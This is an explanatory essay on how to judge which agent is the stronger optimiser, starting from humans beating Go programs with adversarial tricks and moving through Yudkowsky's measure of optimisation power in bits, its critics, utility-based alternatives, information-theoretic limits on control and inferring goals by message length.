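*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes an August 2026 live stream in which Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the top Go programs by "playing dumb". He said researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones and then found that people could copy the method, even while giving the program nine stones. His account closely matches what Wang and colleagues reported, though a remark in a live stream doesn't establish which current programs are vulnerable.

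Ke added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick at the time. No one has tested this, but it is plausible. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a specially trained opponent won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, with 800 visits per move.

A month before Ke's remarks, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that he lost the first game but won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. The score alone does not show that Shin was now the stronger player.

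But Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the first game, he also had five hours to think, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move and was not allowed to calculate during Shin's turns. His win suggests two stones were enough to make up for KataGo's advantage under those conditions, though three games are not many. It doesn't suggest he would win without the handicap.

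### Stronger against whom?

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that KataGo and programs like it are not superhuman, because strong human players can beat them. Most people who call KataGo superhuman mean that it would beat any professional who played normally, which is also true. The two sides disagree about which games should count, but hardly at all about what would happen in any particular game.

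A claim that one agent is stronger than another therefore has to specify the opponents. It could be about games between the two agents, their average scores against some group of players, or how each would do against the opponent most likely to beat it. The Go program KataGo does better than a human professional by the first two standards, but an attacker can beat it with tricks that wouldn't work on the professional.

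Which agent wins also depends on conditions such as the rules, the handicap and how long each side can search. The passing trick worked only under certain scoring rules, and some of the later attacks mostly stopped working when KataGo searched for longer.

Finally, anyone who claims that one agent is stronger should say whether the opponent may study the agent beforehand, and how thoroughly. Wang and colleagues' adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, while Pelrine needed only some game records. It also matters whether the agent can learn in return. A human professional who fell for the ring attack would probably work out what had happened and avoid it next time, but a fixed copy of KataGo will keep losing to it.

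We can then turn "KataGo is stronger than any human player" into a testable claim. For example, KataGo's May 2024 network, with 65,536 visits per move and no handicap, should win nearly all its games against professionals who have not studied its weaknesses. The unqualified claim that it will beat anyone a professional can beat has more content in Popper's sense, but it is false.

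## Can optimisation power be measured in bits?

Elo ratings measure players' strength relative to one another, so they can't be given to optimisers that have no opponent, such as natural selection or a friend driving you to the airport. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure that would apply to these as well. It compares the outcome an agent reached with all the outcomes that could have happened instead.

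To calculate it, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best for the agent. Then find the share of them that are at least as good as the one it reached, and take minus the logarithm of that share to base 2:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose the drive to the airport has ten junctions with two possible turnings at each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. Suppose also that every route gets there, that no two take the same time, and that the driver wants to arrive as early as possible. If she takes the fastest route, only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as hers, so she scores 10 bits. If she takes the 128th fastest, one outcome in eight is at least as good as hers, so she scores 3 bits.

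| Route taken | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2nd fastest | 1/512 | 9 bits |
| 10th fastest | about 1/102 | 6.7 bits |
| 128th fastest | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| 512th fastest | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Slowest | 1 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. In a race with 1,024 runners, moving up from second place to first therefore adds one bit, and so does moving up from last place to 512th, although the first change may save two seconds and the second an hour.

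Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the shares soon become tiny. You would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times before you got a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let you combine some scores by adding them. An agent that gets the best possible result in two unrelated tasks, worth 10 bits and 3 bits, scores 13 bits for the pair. For lesser results, the combined score may not equal the sum, because a good result in one task can make up for a poor one in the other.

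### The default distribution

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which they rarely are. In a discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several proposals of this kind, one contributor gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room can be either tidy or untidy, counting gives the robot one bit for tidying it. But the room is very unlikely to end up tidy without the robot. If the chance were one in 2,048, 11 bits would be a more sensible score.

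We can get that answer by replacing the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability that each outcome would have without the optimiser. The power shown in reaching an outcome *x* is then:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*, by default)

Yudkowsky describes the measure of optimisation power as how surprised you would be by the result if you thought no optimisers were around.

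If an agent's results vary, we average its scores. A driver who takes the fastest route half the time and the 128th fastest the other half averages 6.5 bits. One of Yudkowsky's readers showed why an average is better than a total. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely positions, only one of them best, scores 3 bits. Solving it again brings the total to 6 bits, but the machine is no stronger. The reader suggested calling the bits from particular attempts the optimisation the machine has exerted, and the expected number per attempt its power. The observed average is only an estimate of that power, and a lucky run can make it too high.

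Even a driver who tosses a coin at every junction averages about 1.4 bits. About half the time she gets a route in the faster half, which is worth at least one bit, and sometimes she gets a much better one. Only a driver who always took the slowest route would average zero, so a score means little until we compare it with the default's score.

### Turning strength into a forecast

On this measure, believing that A is a stronger optimiser than B means expecting A to average more bits than B from the same starting point, with the same preferences and the same default.

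Take the observer who gave Kasparov a 60% chance of beating Mr G, with 30% for a draw and 10% for a loss. As the default, let a player of Mr G's own strength sit in Kasparov's chair, with a 30% chance of a win, 40% of a draw and 30% of a loss. A win is then worth log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits. The default player does at least as well as a draw 70% of the time, so a draw is worth 0.51 bits. The observer expects Kasparov to average

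0.6 × 1.74 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 1.20 bits a game,

compared with 0.73 bits for the default player.

The observer calculated these figures from his forecast of wins, draws and losses, so they add nothing to what he already expected of the game. In chess, a sceptic seems right to say that a player's record and rating are all we need, and that talk of optimisation power only distracts us from asking about recent form. The driver and the tidying robot have no ratings, but with a default distribution we can still make a forecast that their results could refute.

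The condition about preferences matters because a low score can show either that an agent is weak or that its goal is hard. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote two critical posts about the measure in 2012, imagines two systems that are identical except that one wants to write a brilliant sonnet and the other wants to write one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The measure will normally rate the second system lower, because it won't get what it wants. Yet the two are equally capable, and Armstrong thinks the more ambitious one may well be the more dangerous.

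### The ceiling

If the default player wins half her games, ignoring draws, a win is worth one bit. A player who wins 99% of the time averages 0.99 bits, and one who never loses averages 1 bit, however strong she is. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave an extreme example, in which an AI wants only that a certain coin not land heads the next time anyone flips it. The AI vaporises the coin, then encloses a star to power an endless search of the universe, in case it was tricked and the coin still exists. It has exerted at most about one bit of optimisation power, because the coin had a 50% chance of not landing heads anyway.

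One way to raise the ceiling is to choose a harder task. The weaker the default player is compared with the opponent, the more a win is worth. With the Elo formula, and again without draws, we get:

| Opponent's lead over the default player | Default chance of winning | Value of a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 1 bit |
| 400 points | 9.1% | 3.5 bits |
| 800 points | 1.0% | 6.7 bits |
| 1,200 points | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

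A longer match also helps. Ten games against an equal opponent can go in 1,024 ways, so winning all ten is worth 10 bits. For a player who wants as many wins as possible, nine wins are worth only 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 sequences contain at least nine wins. Seven wins are worth 2.5 bits.

Any fixed task has a maximum score, and the score doesn't measure strength beyond what is needed to reach it, just as a match against a human barely shows how much stronger a top chess engine is. Two agents that both reach the maximum may therefore differ greatly in strength.

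### Which outcomes, and compared with what?

The score depends on which outcomes we include. Armstrong describes a program that must print a whole number, the smaller the better, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle numbers of up to ten digits, the program scores 33 bits by counting. If it can handle twenty digits, the program scores 66, although its task is no harder. Another critic pointed out that compressing the human genome doesn't become harder if we allow programs of up to ten gigabytes instead of one. The search may never reach the additional programs.

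A contributor to the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that almost any agent can be made to look powerful by changing the list of outcomes. If the list includes a huge number of ways in which the laws of physics might break down, all ranked at the bottom, then any agent that doesn't cause such a breakdown does better than nearly every outcome on the list.

The default distribution prevents this trick by giving the additional outcomes a probability of zero, since the laws of physics would have held anyway. It can also settle the printer case, but only once we say what would have happened without the program. If a monkey would have been hitting the number keys, a printer with more digits does make 0 a less likely result, but if the printer would have printed 0 when left alone, the program has achieved nothing. The measure therefore depends less on the choice of outcomes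 but heavily on the choice of baseline.

In a game, we can find a baseline by replacing the player with another, but it is harder to find one for the drive to the airport. Yudkowsky can't simply use his beliefs as they are, because he believes that his friend will get there whichever way she turns. To get a baseline of random turns, he has to ignore her competence as a driver but keep everything else he knows about the city. Demski finds this artificial. He says it's often clear how to do it, but there is no general method, and any such method would probably have to identify the agent first. He therefore regards the measure as a check on agents we have already found, not as a way to find them.

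Armstrong raised a similar problem about the outcomes themselves. A complete description of the world's final state includes the agent, so a world in which the agent never existed can't end in exactly the same state. This means we can't ask how probable that state would have been without the agent. Instead, we have to count two worlds as the same outcome if they match in the ways that matter. In chess, the categories of win, draw and loss already do this. For a company or an AI with wide effects on the world, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and the number of bits will depend on that decision.

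Unlike a chess game, running a company has no set end, so it is also unclear when to judge the result. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that if a process goes on indefinitely, we have to either choose a moment to judge it or find a way to combine its good and bad periods. A ranking alone offers little help with combining them, because we can't average "third best" and "ninth best" until we have given them numbers.

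### Power, effort and luck

A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks us to imagine two adjacent buttons, one that gives you a taco and one that gives you the best possible world. They are equally easy to press, but the measure assigns vastly more bits to pressing the second.

The number of bits depends partly on the baseline. If the default is a world without the buttons, getting the best possible world is worth an enormous number of bits, but that figure measures what the person and the button achieve together, and most of the credit belongs to whoever built the button. If the default is somebody who presses one of the two buttons at random, the figure is one bit, which is what the person adds by choosing correctly. Similarly, getting a taco is worth more bits in a desert than in Berkeley, because you were less likely to have one anyway. The reader accepted that a default distribution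 could account for this, but thought that working out the right one was "the entire problem".

Even with an agreed baseline, the measure doesn't depend on how an agent got its result, so luck, wealth and inside information count in full. Armstrong notes that an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, but he doesn't consider this a fault, since we may want to know how powerful the king is. Another of Yudkowsky's readers imagines that the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve more than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that raw bits were not intelligence, and reserved that word for agents that use their resources efficiently and succeed in many kinds of task.

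The measure also leaves out the number of attempts. Armstrong's earlier post, *How to measure optimisation power*, takes up a definition by which a solution so good that you would need a million random tries to match it is worth 19.9 bits, and asks what "a million random tries" means. We can answer that for the simplest search, which generates options at random and keeps the best. It averages 1.4 bits after one try, like the driver with the coin, 10.8 bits after a thousand tries, and 20.8 after a million. Each doubling of the tries adds about one bit. An expert who finds a one-in-a-million solution on the first try therefore scores slightly less than the average for a machine that tries a million options at random.

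Critics thought this showed that "power" was the wrong word. One reader said years later that the discussion had helped to separate two ideas, power and effort. Power is what you notice about other agents when you see only their effects on the world. Effort depends on how they search, which matters if you are designing the search or paying for it. An observer at a chess match is interested in power because she wants to know who will win, even if the winner is a program that examines a hundred million positions.

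An easy task can be worth more bits of optimisation power than a hard one. A reader called Toby compared two tasks in which a program must output ten million bits. In one, no two neighbouring bits may be equal, and in the other, the bits must form a sound file of a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, 0101… and 1010…, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings are pleasant songs, so writing one is worth fewer bits, although it is much harder for us. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating string seems easy because we immediately think of a short program that prints it. Someone who could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong" would find it harder to produce than a song. He concluded that what impresses people is more complicated than optimisation power, because it depends on which solutions they find obvious.

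### Does the power disappear when we understand the agent?

An observer who knows exactly how a robot works is not surprised when it tidies the room. If bits measure surprise, the robot seems to lose optimisation power as we learn more about it. Garrett Baker, a critic of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, concluded that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimiser". He compared this approach to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts what we see.

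Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of optimisation, disagreed with Baker about which surprise matters. He replied that the measure concerns how surprised you would be by a tidy room if you thought there were no optimiser, even if you know there is one. He added that the number of bits measures how much optimisation happens, as length measures an object, but does not define optimisation. He defines a system as optimising when its state moves up an ordering.

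The robot example shows that Altair is right, because the robot's 11 bits come entirely from how unlikely the room was to become tidy by itself. If we studied the household and halved our estimate of that chance to one in 4,096, the robot would score 12 bits, so learning more can also raise the score. Studying the robot's circuits would not change it.

Baker's supporters had a deeper worry. Only one world is actual, and we merely imagine the untidy room that would have existed without the robot, so it seems strange that the robot's power should depend on it. One answer is to run an experiment. We could make the room untidy, leave it alone and record what happens, then make it untidy in the same way and record what happens with the robot in it.

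This works well if the room's behaviour varies from one trial to the next. But suppose we knew enough about one particular room to be certain what would happen in it without the robot. If it would have stayed untidy, the default probability of a tidy room is zero, and the robot scores infinitely many bits for tidying it. If it would have become tidy anyway, the robot scores none. A measure in bits is useful only if the default spreads its probability over several outcomes. In practice, we get that spread by considering many similar cases, such as different rooms or games, and the result depends somewhat on which cases we count as similar.

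### Ten bits of power and ten bits of evidence

Yudkowsky says that a highly optimised result is strong evidence that an optimiser produced it. If a result this good had only one chance in 1,024 of happening by default, we might count it as 10 bits of evidence for an optimiser.

A reader objected that this was the fallacy behind the misuse of p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if only chance is at work. But to weigh the evidence, we need the probability of the actual result under each hypothesis. If we know that any optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimiser, even though it was very unlikely to happen by chance.

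One of three drivers is taking you to the airport. A random driver is equally likely to take any of the 1,024 routes, a competent driver is equally likely to take any of the 128 fastest, and an expert takes one of the four fastest. You arrive by the 128th fastest route, which represents 3 bits of optimisation power because one in eight routes is at least as fast. The random driver had a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking this route and the competent driver had a 1 in 128 chance, so the result is also 3 bits of evidence for the competent driver over the random one. It rules out the expert, who would never have taken this route.

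Here the power and the evidence for the competent driver are equal only because the route was the worst she would ever take. The fastest route would have counted as 10 bits of power, but it would still have given only 3 bits of evidence for the competent driver over the random driver, and 8 bits for the expert over the random one.

The reader noted one case in which Yudkowsky's inference works. If an optimiser is equally likely to achieve any number of bits, each additional bit of power adds a bit of evidence. But we usually know more than that about the agents we are comparing. Anyone who thinks A is stronger than B should therefore work out how probable A's actual results are on each view, as we did with Anna and Ben's chess games. The bits are a way of scoring results, and we can't simply read them as evidence. (We also need to know what the agent wants, since any string of coin tosses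 could be exactly what some mind was aiming at.)

### How much better is a better outcome?

The measure uses only the order of the outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. Armstrong illustrated this with eight equally likely outcomes, worth 0 to 7 to the agent. Reaching the outcome worth 6 scores 2 bits. An agent with an even chance of getting 7 or 4 averages the same, because those outcomes score 3 bits and 1 bit. If the best outcome were worth ten trillion instead of 7, the gamble would be far better than a certain 6, but its average score would still be 2 bits.

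The measure can even give a higher score to an agent that does worse by its own standards. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4. A cautious agent always gets the outcome worth 3, while a gambler gets the one worth 4 half the time and the one worth 0 the other half.

| | Average value | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Gambler | 2 | 0.79 bits |

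It would be strange to call the gambler a stronger optimiser if both want the highest average value.

Altair accepts that a ranking can't settle choices between gambles. He thinks an agent needs numerical values to make those choices, but optimisation in general, including natural selection, needs only an ordering. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* replies that almost everything we want to measure involves chance. We can't tell from a ranking alone whether an even chance of the best and third-best outcomes is better than a 90% chance of the second-best and a 10% chance of the fourth. We can compare the two by averaging their bits, but that treats the bits as values, and it might be better to use the agent's real values instead.

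Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the average of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. But the function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. An agent with utilities of 0, 3 and 4 makes the same choices as one with utilities of 10, 16 and 18, which are the first agent's utilities doubled, plus 10. A measure of optimisation power should therefore give both agents the same score.

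*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid this problem by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. The score then depends on the share of the default's average utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. Doubling the utilities or adding 10 to them doesn't change the score.

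But adding an outcome that never happens does change the score. Suppose we include a catastrophe with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero. All three of the original outcomes are then about a million better than the worst. The best one now supplies almost exactly a third of the total, so reaching it scores 1.58 bits. As the imaginary outcome gets worse, the score rises until it is the same as Yudkowsky's and the differences in utility no longer count. The post is wrong to say that a bad enough imaginary outcome can make the score as low as we like. Either way, an event that nobody expects should not affect how powerful an agent is.

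### Wentworth's link with description length

In 2021, John Wentworth, another researcher on the mathematics of agency, connected utility with bits in a different way. A code for reporting outcomes can give short names to those the agent likes and long names to those it doesn't. When the agent gets what it wants, the world then takes fewer bits to describe in this code.

To build the code, give each outcome a probability in proportion to 2ᵘ, where *u* is its utility. For utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the powers of two are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, so the probabilities are 4%, 32% and 64%. The ideal length for an outcome's name is minus the logarithm of its probability:

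| Utility | Probability in the code | Length of name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4.64 bits |
| 3 | 32% | 1.64 bits |
| 4 | 64% | 0.64 bits |

Each extra unit of utility shortens an outcome's name by exactly one bit. The cautious agent's outcomes take 1.64 bits to name and the gambler's take 2.64 on average, so the cautious agent scores one bit better, which matches its higher average utility. Maximising average utility is therefore the same as minimising the average length of the name.

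These "bits" are just units of utility, so they don't give us an independent unit. If we write the same preferences as 0, 6 and 8, the cautious agent comes out two bits ahead instead of one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that the equivalence is as strong as it could be, and therefore doesn't provide a useful measure of power.

### An impossibility result

Later in 2023, the researchers behind that review wrote down what they wanted from a measure based on utility and asked whether anything could satisfy it. They had six formal requirements:

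- The score changes smoothly as the probabilities and utilities change.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- An agent that leaves average utility where it was by default scores zero.
- Of two agents, the one that achieves higher average utility scores higher.
- If an agent behaves in one way with some probability and otherwise in another, its score is the corresponding average of the two scores.

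They also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning more than a restatement of average utility, and not to behave weirdly, as the score with the imaginary catastrophe does.

They proved that any measure satisfying the six requirements *is* average utility in disguise. The requirement about averages means that we can work out an agent's score by giving each outcome a number and averaging. The one about higher utility means that these numbers must put all gambles in the same order as the agent's utilities do. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they must then be those utilities with a different zero and unit. The zero has to be the default's average, and all that remains is to choose the unit. One could use the difference between two particular outcomes, for example:

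power = (agent's average utility − default's average utility) / (utility of outcome 1 − utility of outcome 2)

This works for comparing agents with the same preferences, but it adds no information beyond their utilities. The researchers allowed that some cleverly chosen unit might still be interesting, so the proof is a strong reason not to look for one, but not a conclusive one.

Yudkowsky's measure satisfies three of the six requirements. It doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of the utilities, because it uses only their order, and it is an average by construction. It fails the requirement about zero, as the example of the driver with the coin shows, and the requirement about higher utility, as the example of the gambler shows. It also jumps when two outcomes swap places in the ranking, however close their utilities are.

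Garrabrant suggested dropping the requirement about averages. His measure starts from how much an agent disturbs the default distribution, whatever its goals. The agent's power is the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do as well as it did, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count. The disturbance can be measured in bits by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average evidence per trial, when the default process is operating, that it is operating rather than the disturbed one. Garrabrant's measure satisfies the other five requirements.

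It also treats very strong players differently. Suppose again that the default player wins half her games and nobody draws:

| Chance of winning | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |
| 91% | 0.91 bits | 0.80 bits |
| 99% | 0.99 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.999 bits | 3.98 bits |

If Anna and Ben are really equal, each game gives an average of 0.80 bits of evidence against her 400-point lead, the same figure as in the second row. Garrabrant's measure has no ceiling, so it separates a player who loses one game in a hundred from one who loses one in a thousand. But a player who is certain to win scores infinity, so two such players would be as hard to tell apart as before.

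### What can one bit of observation buy?

The driver can take the fastest route only if she knows something about the traffic. This suggests that an agent's power might be limited by how much it has observed.

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit of this kind, first in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (1999) and then at greater length in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). They studied controllers that try to make a system's final state more predictable. The uncertainty about a state is its entropy, which is the average number of bits needed to say which state the system is in. For eight equally likely states, it is 3 bits. Their theorem is:

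reduction in entropy ≤ greatest reduction possible without observing + information in the controller's actions

The last term is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action, which is the average number of bits we would learn about the state by seeing the action. Each bit of observation can therefore reduce entropy by at most one extra bit.

A light that is equally likely to be on or off has one bit of entropy. Somebody who can press the switch but can't see the light can't reduce this entropy, because the light is equally likely to be on or off whether or not she presses it. If she can see the light, she can press the switch only when it is on, so that it always ends up off. She then uses the one bit she observed to remove one bit of entropy.

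The proof sorts the cases by what the controller did. In the cases where she pressed the switch, she behaved just like a blind controller who always presses it, so she can't have reduced the entropy in those cases by more than the best blind controller could. She can do better overall only because the cases were already sorted when she acted, and the sorting contributes exactly as many bits as one can learn about the initial state from her actions.

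*Do-Divergence* applies a related bound to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens and closes a tiny door between two halves of a box of gas. To gather *n* molecules in one half, the demon's actions must carry at least *n* bits of information about its observations of them.

We can also use Touchette and Lloyd's bound in reverse, to show that an agent must have had information about its environment. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player tries to match it. If she succeeds, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The computer's pick has 5 bits of entropy. Over many rounds, the output has only 2.83 bits, so she has removed 2.17. A blind player could never remove more than 1 bit in this game, even if the computer favoured some strings over others, so she must have at least 1.17 bits of information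 about the string. If she was in fact seeing the first four digits and always guessing 1 for the last, she had 4 bits, well above the bound.

A robot that reliably wrecks a room makes its final state as predictable as one that reliably tidies it, so lower entropy doesn't imply a better outcome. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent wants to go out equipped for the weather. If it manages this 99% of the time, it has surely looked at the weather. Touchette and Lloyd's bound can't show that, because an agent that always stays at home without looking gets an even more predictable result. A theorem from 2026 instead measures how close the results come to a chosen goal. It gives a similar limit, with an additional correction term, and shows that the agent that goes out properly equipped must have information about the rain. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021)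 credits Delvenne and Sandberg with an earlier extension of the original analysis from entropy to a broad class of cost functions.

Wentworth measured optimisation differently. He gave an agent a randomly chosen goal and counted how many bits about that goal someone could learn from the outcome. An agent that can produce any of 1,024 results on request has 10 bits of optimisation in this sense. He asked whether one bit of observation could ever add more than one bit of optimisation, guessed that it could not, and then found a counterexample himself.

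Suppose a million switches are locked behind a random 50-bit password, and the agent gets one guess. Without the password, it has a one in 2⁵⁰ chance of unlocking them, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. If it first observes the password, it can set every switch as it likes and controls a million bits, so 50 bits of observation increase its optimisation by about a million bits.

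This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measure something else. Their blind controller may face any starting conditions, including a lock whose password happens to be the one it always tries, so knowing the password helps much less by comparison. A real intruder faces the password that the owner actually chose. In most settings there is no such lock, and a bit of information helps much less. But there is no general limit on how much an agent can do with a little information, so an observer can't judge an agent's power just by counting the bits it has received.

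## What if the agent's goal is unknown?

To measure an agent's strength, an observer has to know its goal. At a chess match he can get this from the rules, and the passenger knows where his friend is heading because she offered to take him there. An observer without such information might infer the goal from what the agent achieves, but a critic can object that this is circular. If we call whatever happened the goal, every process is a perfect optimiser, and calling one stronger than another means nothing.

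The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in a 2008 comment on *Optimization*. He pointed out that unless we limit the preferences an agent might have, "we might explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences". He also found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice.

*Measuring Optimization Power* uses coin tosses to illustrate the problem. Suppose you toss a coin 30 times and get a random-looking string of heads and tails. How do you know that no mind wanted exactly that string? There are about a billion possible strings, so if a mind did want this one above all others, the formula for optimisation power gives 30 bits. But you could have made up such a mind for any other string.

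### The survival of the fittest

Critics of Darwin have long made a similar charge against natural selection, which Herbert Spencer summed up in 1864 as the survival of the fittest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, biologists have often encouraged the charge by defining fitness as actual reproductive success. In 1968, C. H. Waddington wrote that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". On that definition, Spencer's phrase means only that the organisms with the most offspring have the most offspring. Pence and Ramsey explain that fitness then can't cause evolutionary outcomes, because it is another name for them.

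*The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (Mills and Beatty, 1979) instead treats an organism's fitness as its propensity, or tendency, to leave offspring in a given environment, whether or not it actually leaves any. An animal can be very fit even if lightning kills it before it breeds, just as a vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If somebody does drop the vase, its fragility helps to explain why it breaks.

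Being a stronger optimiser is also a propensity, so Kasparov can lose to Mr G and still be stronger. Even on this reading, "fitter organisms will probably leave more offspring" is true by definition, and so is "stronger optimisers usually get more of what they want". But claims about particular cases can be false, such as the claim that dark moths are fitter than pale ones in a sooty wood, or that Kasparov is stronger than Mr G.

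Biologists also have to specify which tendency they mean. In the encyclopedia's example, one organism has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three. Both average two a year, but after ten generations the first has 1,024 descendants and the second has 243. (The encyclopedia gives 512 for the first, but ten doublings make 1,024.) Pence and Ramsey instead measure long-run growth across all an organism's possible lines of descent, which gives a fitness of 2 for the first and about 1.73 for the second.

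Biologists know what to count, because natural selection favours descendants in every species. We have no such fixed goal for the mind that might have wanted a string of coin tosses. We can't estimate its propensity to get the strings it likes until we have a way to find out which ones it likes.

### What a goal costs

Yudkowsky's solution is to count the bits needed to describe the goal. Suppose you send a friend a record of everything you observed, in as few bits as possible. You may begin by telling her what a mind wants and how good it is at getting it. She will then expect some outcomes more than others, and you can use shorter codes for those. If this makes the whole message, including the opening, shorter, the goal was worth mentioning. This is a version of Occam's razor called minimum message length.

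Reporting the 30 coin tosses one by one takes 30 bits. Telling your friend that a mind wanted this string takes a few bits more, because you have to spell out the string and also mention the mind. The same is true of any string without a pattern, so calling such a result the goal after the event never saves any bits.

Suppose you have to report where a driver ends each of her trips in a city with 64 districts. If you have no idea where she will go, each report takes 6 bits. You could instead begin with "heads for the airport, 95% reliable". If you choose the reliability from a list of 16 levels, this statement takes 10 bits, six for the district and four for the reliability. After that, reporting each arrival at the airport takes only −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.07 bits.

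| Arrivals at the airport | Without the goal | With the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 bits | 10.07 bits |
| 2 | 12 bits | 10.15 bits |
| 5 | 30 bits | 10.37 bits |
| 20 | 120 bits | 11.48 bits |

Mentioning the goal makes the description longer after one arrival, but shorter after two. A trip to anywhere else takes 10.3 bits, because the remaining 5% of the probability is spread over 63 districts. If the third trip ended somewhere else, the description that mentions the goal would again be longer, at 20.4 bits against 18.

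A driver's first trip can't count in full both as evidence of what the driver wants and as a success in getting it. Yudkowsky describes evidence as a kind of fuel. We use some of it to establish that there is an optimiser, some to infer its goal and some to infer its power. If the resulting beliefs predict the remaining evidence well enough to make up for what we used, we make what he calls an "epistemic profit".

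Assigning the driver a new goal for each trip, such as district 17 on Monday and district 42 on Tuesday, would make every trip a success but never give a net saving, because each destination takes 6 bits to state and saves at most 6. If she repeats the same seven destinations every week, the whole timetable takes 46 bits to state, and the total saving exceeds that on the eighth trip. A complicated goal can therefore still help predict behaviour, as long as it lasts.

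In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky similarly wrote that most of the things we usefully call optimisers have preferences that stay stable for longer than the gaps between our observations. Agents of the same kind, such as human beings, also often want similar things, so some goals take fewer bits to state. For example, if half of all taxi trips from a certain hotel go to the airport, a good code can name the airport as a passenger's destination in one bit instead of six.

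A critic could try to cheat by inventing a language in which one short word means "the exact list of trips this driver made". In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses a similar trick with black-and-white pictures made of 900 dots, which take 900 bits each to send dot by dot. The trick is to name one of the pictures F and send only the letter. This saves nothing, because the names have to belong to a system that can describe any such picture, and naming all the possible pictures takes up to 900 bits each.

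The description "heads for the airport" might still be a few bits longer in one sensible language than in another. This could change whether assuming that goal starts to save more bits than it uses after two arrivals or three, but it would make little difference after 20.

### A weak driver or a different goal?

Message length can also help us compare the strength of two agents whose goals we had to infer. Suppose Anna and Ben each make 20 trips, and 19 of Anna's and 12 of Ben's end at the airport. The table shows how many bits it takes to report each person's trips if we describe that person as 95% or 60% reliable, excluding the 10 bits for the opening.

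| | 95% reliable | 60% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Anna (19 arrivals) | 11.7 bits | 21.3 bits |
| Ben (12 arrivals) | 83.3 bits | 67.2 bits |

The higher figure fits Anna and the lower one fits Ben, and either description is better than using 120 bits with no goal. We can therefore conclude that Anna is more reliable than Ben at reaching the airport, and predict that she will do better over the next 20 trips.

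But Ben may not be a weak driver. If his other eight trips all ended at the hospital, he probably meant to go there. Adding a second destination to his description would take about six more bits and save about 48. If the eight trips ended in eight different districts with no apparent pattern, we can't make this saving, and it is more reasonable to think he gets lost.

We could also describe Anna as wanting to avoid the airport and being very bad at it. This description predicts the same trips and takes about as many bits to state. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that Occam's razor is not enough to infer the preferences of irrational agents, and this is a simple example of the difficulty. With a human driver, we could ask her where she wants to go, or notice whether she is upset when she sees the terminal.

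We can call Anna a strong optimiser without knowing how she feels about reaching the airport. The claim is that she reliably brings about the top-ranked outcome in an ordering that puts the airport first.

### Fixed ends and varied means

A tram that runs to the airport would produce the same 20 arrivals as a good driver, and the same short message would describe both. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always lands heads. Saying that the coin *wants* to land heads adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" already predicts every flip. A short message shows a regularity, but we need something more before we attribute it to a goal.

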